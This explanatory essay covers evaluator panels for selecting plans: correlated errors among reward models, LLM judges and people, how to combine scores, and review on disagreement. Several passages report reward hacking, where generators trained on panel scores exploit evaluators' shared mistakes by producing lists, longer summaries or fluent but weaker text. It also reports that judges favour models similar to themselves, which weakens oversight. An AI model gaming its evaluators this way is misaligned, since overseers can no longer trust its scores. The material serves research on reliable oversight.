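Requiring unanimous approval also means rejecting some good plans. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) traces this trade-off to Sah and Stiglitz's 1980s work on how organisations approve proposals. Suppose each of three evaluators independently approves 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones.

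| Approval rule | Good plans approved | Bad plans approved |
|---|---|---|
| All three must approve | 51% | 1% |
| Two of three must approve | 90% | 10% |
| One approval is enough | 99% | 49% |

An office with many good plans among its forty candidates can lose half of the good ones without much harm, since it will carry out only one plan. If only one of the forty is good, requiring unanimity does much more harm because it may reject that plan.

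### How shared errors limit the gain

Suppose each of k evaluators makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The error in their average then has variance

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Adding evaluators shrinks the second term, but the first term, ρσ², stays the same however many there are.

If quality has variance 1 and is independent of the errors, a fraction 1/(1 + error variance) of a winner's score advantage reflects higher quality. The table assumes σ² = 1 and normal distributions, and gives the winner's true quality in standard deviations above the average plan.

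| Evaluators | Real share, ρ = 0 | Real share, ρ = 0.5 | True quality of the best of 100, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 1.77 |
| 3 | 75% | 60% | 1.94 |
| 5 | 83% | 62.5% | 1.98 |
| 10 | 91% | 64.5% | 2.01 |
| No limit | 100% | 66.7% | 2.05 |

With a correlation of 0.5, using five evaluators improves the winning plan by about 12%. One evaluator could match that by choosing from about 240 plans instead of 100, but the extra plans might do harm if errors are heavy-tailed.

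The formula for the effective number of correlated samples also applies to evaluators. With a correlation of ρ = 0.5, five evaluators are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and adding more never raises this above two.

In this model, averaging is the best of the three rules. When errors are normally distributed and equally large for every plan, the spread of the scores is unrelated to the error in their average, so penalizing disagreement adds noise to the ranking without removing any error. Taking the lowest of five scores does the same, and lowers the real share from 62.5% to about 58%.

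The cautious rules help when large errors are rare and affect one evaluator at a time. Suppose 2% of plans contain a misplaced decimal point that makes them look brilliant, and each evaluator misses it 10% of the time. With one evaluator, a plan with this error wins about 18% of selections from 100 candidates. If five evaluators missed these errors independently and the office judged each plan by its lowest score, such a plan would almost never win.

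But perhaps one slip in 100 is in a table that none of the five evaluators checks. A plan with an unnoticed slip then wins 2% of selections from 100 candidates and 18% from 1,000. The panel lets the office consider ten times as many plans at the same risk, but slips that all five miss still limit how many it can safely consider.

### The first experiments with reward models

Coste and colleagues adapted OpenAI's experiment on overoptimization, using five small reward models as evaluators. A reward model with 7 billion parameters set the standard of true quality. The five evaluators shared training data and differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting values of the part that outputs the score. The main tests used evaluators with 44 million parameters and up to 12,500 answers per prompt. In some runs the researchers mislabelled 25% of the training comparisons.

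With accurate labels, all three rules ended with true quality up to about 30% higher than a single evaluator achieved on average. With noisy labels, the gain reached about 75%. Averaging still led to overoptimization when labels were noisy, but using the lowest score or penalizing disagreement did not. Adding a fourth evaluator helped noticeably, but a fifth usually added little.

The cautious rules were less effective when the researchers trained the generator on the combined scores, reducing overoptimization but preventing it only with a small KL penalty. A single evaluator needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which lowered quality. With noisy labels, the variance among the evaluators' scores grew about 2.5 times during training on their average, compared with about 20% under the disagreement penalty. This suggests that the generator trained on the average was exploiting individual evaluators'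 mistakes.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether it matters how the evaluators differ. They pretrained five language models of each size from scratch with different random seeds, which also changed the sample of text each model saw. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each language model, giving 25 per task and size. Reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two that came from different pretrained models disagreed about which of 16 candidates was best more than half the time.

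The researchers then built panels of five evaluators and used them to select summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than one taken from the generator without selection.

| Evaluator | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five from the same pretrained model | 87.3% |
| Five from different pretrained models | 90% |

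Reward models that share pretraining probably share errors because pretraining largely determines which features of a text a model can tell apart. Training on comparisons then adjusts how much each feature counts. If a pretrained model barely distinguishes a confident tone from sound reasoning, every reward model built on it is likely to confuse the two, while one built on a separately pretrained model may not. In the experiment, reward models with the same pretraining as the one that picked the winner rated that winner more highly than reward models with different pretraining did.

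Giving panel members different pretraining did not remove the errors that came from the comparisons themselves. When the researchers trained generators on the scores of such panels, about half of the assistant's replies became lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original, while those from generators trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. The panel members mostly agreed in scoring these changes as improvements. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that enlarging a panel removes independent errors, but the outcome converges on whatever the members' shared bias favours.

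Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between the combining rules, and averaging usually did best or close to it. They selected from at most 64 candidates, which may be why they saw less benefit from cautious rules than Coste and colleagues did.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, also found little difference between six rules for choosing among 32 answers to school mathematics problems. None clearly beat the plain average of five evaluators. The panel chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than its members did on average. But it was right on only 10% of the problems, while a perfect evaluator would have been right on about 37%.

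### Panels of language-model judges

An office could also build a panel from several companies' leading language models. These models still make many of the same mistakes, even though the panel looks more diverse than five reward models with different seeds. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

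*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much shared errors weaken a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The study scored their answers against the majority view of 100 people per item. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On three other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, although identifying that judge requires items with known answers. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

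Better weighting can't do much about this. Kohli compared the panel with a simulated one whose members had the same accuracy but voted independently. The best stable weighting method closed at most 11% of the gap between the two panels.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared panels of more recent models on 400 pairs of answers from the RewardBench test. The trio in the table is GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

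| Panel | Average accuracy of members | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Six leading and five open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The most independent panel was not the most accurate, because its weaker members made many more errors. On a second test, about the safety of answers, the trio's members had a smaller advantage in accuracy, and the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% against the trio's 68.0%. Adding a weaker evaluator therefore helps only if its errors are different enough to make up for its lower accuracy.

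Panels can still be worthwhile. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked product data with a panel of 21 judges, each a different combination of model and prompt. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but it outperformed each of its members. Judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a model family helped more than adding a prompt.

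The evaluators' similarity to the generator matters as well. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. If the office's generator and evaluators all make the same mistake about why buses run late, the whole panel will judge plans based on that mistake to be sound.

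### Adding people to the panel

People seem to make more varied mistakes than models. Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on the tasks where nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5. That comparison favours people because the human group's majority view served as the correct answer. It also treats the people as interchangeable, which hides any habits some of them share.

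Comparisons with people can also overstate how well model judges perform. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that merging several people's ratings into one label often makes model judges appear to match or surpass people, because the single label doesn't show how much those people disagreed.

The evidence closest to the transport office's plans comes from *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026). Two specially trained language models and a majority of 48 experts judged the same 89 pitches for management research.

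| | Experts right | Experts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Models right | 24 | 32 |
| Models wrong | 13 | 20 |

Both groups were wrong on 20 pitches, and we would expect about 19 if their errors were independent. Their errors were therefore almost unrelated, though 89 pitches is a small sample. At least one group was right on 78% of the pitches, compared with 63% for the models alone and 42% for the experts alone. But reaching 78% would require knowing which group to believe each time they disagreed.

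*Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) similarly found that adding people to groups of language models made the groups more varied. Mixed groups with randomly chosen members performed between all-human and all-model groups, and only carefully selected mixtures beat groups of strong models.

### What a disagreement penalty misses

A disagreement penalty can respond only to errors that differ between evaluators. Suppose five evaluators all give a plan 85 points. The plan may deserve 85, or it may deserve 60 and all five overrated it by 25. The scores are identical in both cases, so no calculation on them can show which is true. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general and conclude that detecting shared errors requires outside evidence or further assumptions. A small pilot project or a traffic count could supply the outside evidence.

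A shared preference for persuasive writing is one such error. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews above AI-written ones. A language-model judge reversed that order, giving the human reviews 310 points for overall usefulness on a chess-style rating scale and GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490. The paper suggests that the judge rewarded fluency rather than quality. That result comes from one judge, but the lists and long summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment show that an entire panel can share a stylistic preference.

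A penalty can even increase the advantage of a polished plan, because it lowers the scores of plans that evaluators disagree about. The table gives an invented example.

| Plan | True quality | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unusual redesign of the whole network | 80 | 95, 88, 60 | 81 | 60 | 65.9 |
| A polished version of an ordinary plan | 60 | 76, 75, 74 | 75 | 74 | 74.2 |

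The average picks the better plan, but both cautious rules pick the worse one. One evaluator may have marked down the redesign only because it was unfamiliar. A rule that penalises disagreement can't distinguish that low score from the one in the earlier case, which reflected a real fault.

Evaluators can also agree in rejecting good work. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used language-model judges to train two smaller models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The judges came from several companies but were all doubtful about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Under a strict majority vote, a panel of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct answers of this kind in the training data. On questions that weren't in the training data, the trained models then refused to name 85% and 95% of such capitals that they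 had previously been able to name. An office that trains its generator on a panel's approvals could likewise lose a whole category of good plans, and the evaluators' agreement would give no warning.

Even when engineers use a disagreement penalty, its own effect can be hard to establish. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a ranking system that subtracts such a penalty from the average score of several reward models. The paper notes that bias shared by all the models remains, and that its tests compare whole scoring systems, so they don't isolate the penalty's effect.

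### Disagreement as a reason to look closer

The office can investigate when evaluators disagree, instead of deducting points. It could find that the unusual network redesign is sound and that the timetable depends on a bad traffic estimate, whereas a penalty would treat both plans the same way.

Disagreement among judges helps to locate errors. In Kohli's main test, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9% of those. On the other 681 items, the majority was wrong 37% of the time. A reviewer who checked every item with any disagreement would cover about 90% of the panel's errors, but would have to check 68% of the items. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so the workload might be lighter on easier material. An office could also save effort by reviewing only the few plans with the highest average scores.

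Berger and colleagues propose a cheaper procedure for yes-or-no decisions. A person and an AI system judge each case independently. If they agree, their decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. When people are right with probability h, the AI is right with probability m and their errors are independent, the procedure is right with probability

hm + [h(1 − m) + m(1 − h)]·h.

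If each person is right 70% of the time (h) and the AI 80% (m), the procedure is right 82.6% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a majority vote of three people. It takes 1.38 human judgements per case on average, while the majority vote takes 2.42 even if the third person votes only when the first two disagree. In six real datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and political forecasts, the procedure was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than the human majority vote and needed 28–44% fewer human judgements. The advantage shrinks when the person and the AI tend to make the same mistakes.

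Human review adds less when the AI is far more accurate than the reviewer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used tasks on which AI beat people by 19 points on average. Bringing in people when the AI had low confidence improved on the AI alone by only about 0.3 points.

A single evaluator's low confidence can also trigger a review. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) accepts the confident verdicts of a cheap judge and passes the rest to a stronger one. Across 4,850 judgements, the cheap judge was 1.7 points less accurate than GPT-6 and cost 277 times less. But on prose without a reference answer, every language-model judge in the study was close to chance and still confident. Bus plans are prose of this kind, so the cheap judge might accept many bad plans without passing them to the stronger one.

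Adding more models may not catch these confident mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 confident errors by a judge that works differently from ordinary language models. The median verdict of three language-model judges repeated the error in 82 of them.

Shared errors cause no disagreement, so the office also needs to check some plans that every evaluator liked. If 9% of unanimous verdicts are wrong, as in Kohli's test, a random sample of 30 has a 94% chance of including at least one mistake. Recognising the mistake may require a trial on one bus route instead of another reader's opinion. Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find the mistakes that judges share, and their more elaborate methods needed about 100 such examples.

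Closer inspection also adds another round of selection. If the office sends one plan after another to the same reviewer until one passes, the plan that passes may be the one whose faults that reviewer is worst at spotting. The office should count these reviews as retries and set a limit on them in advance.
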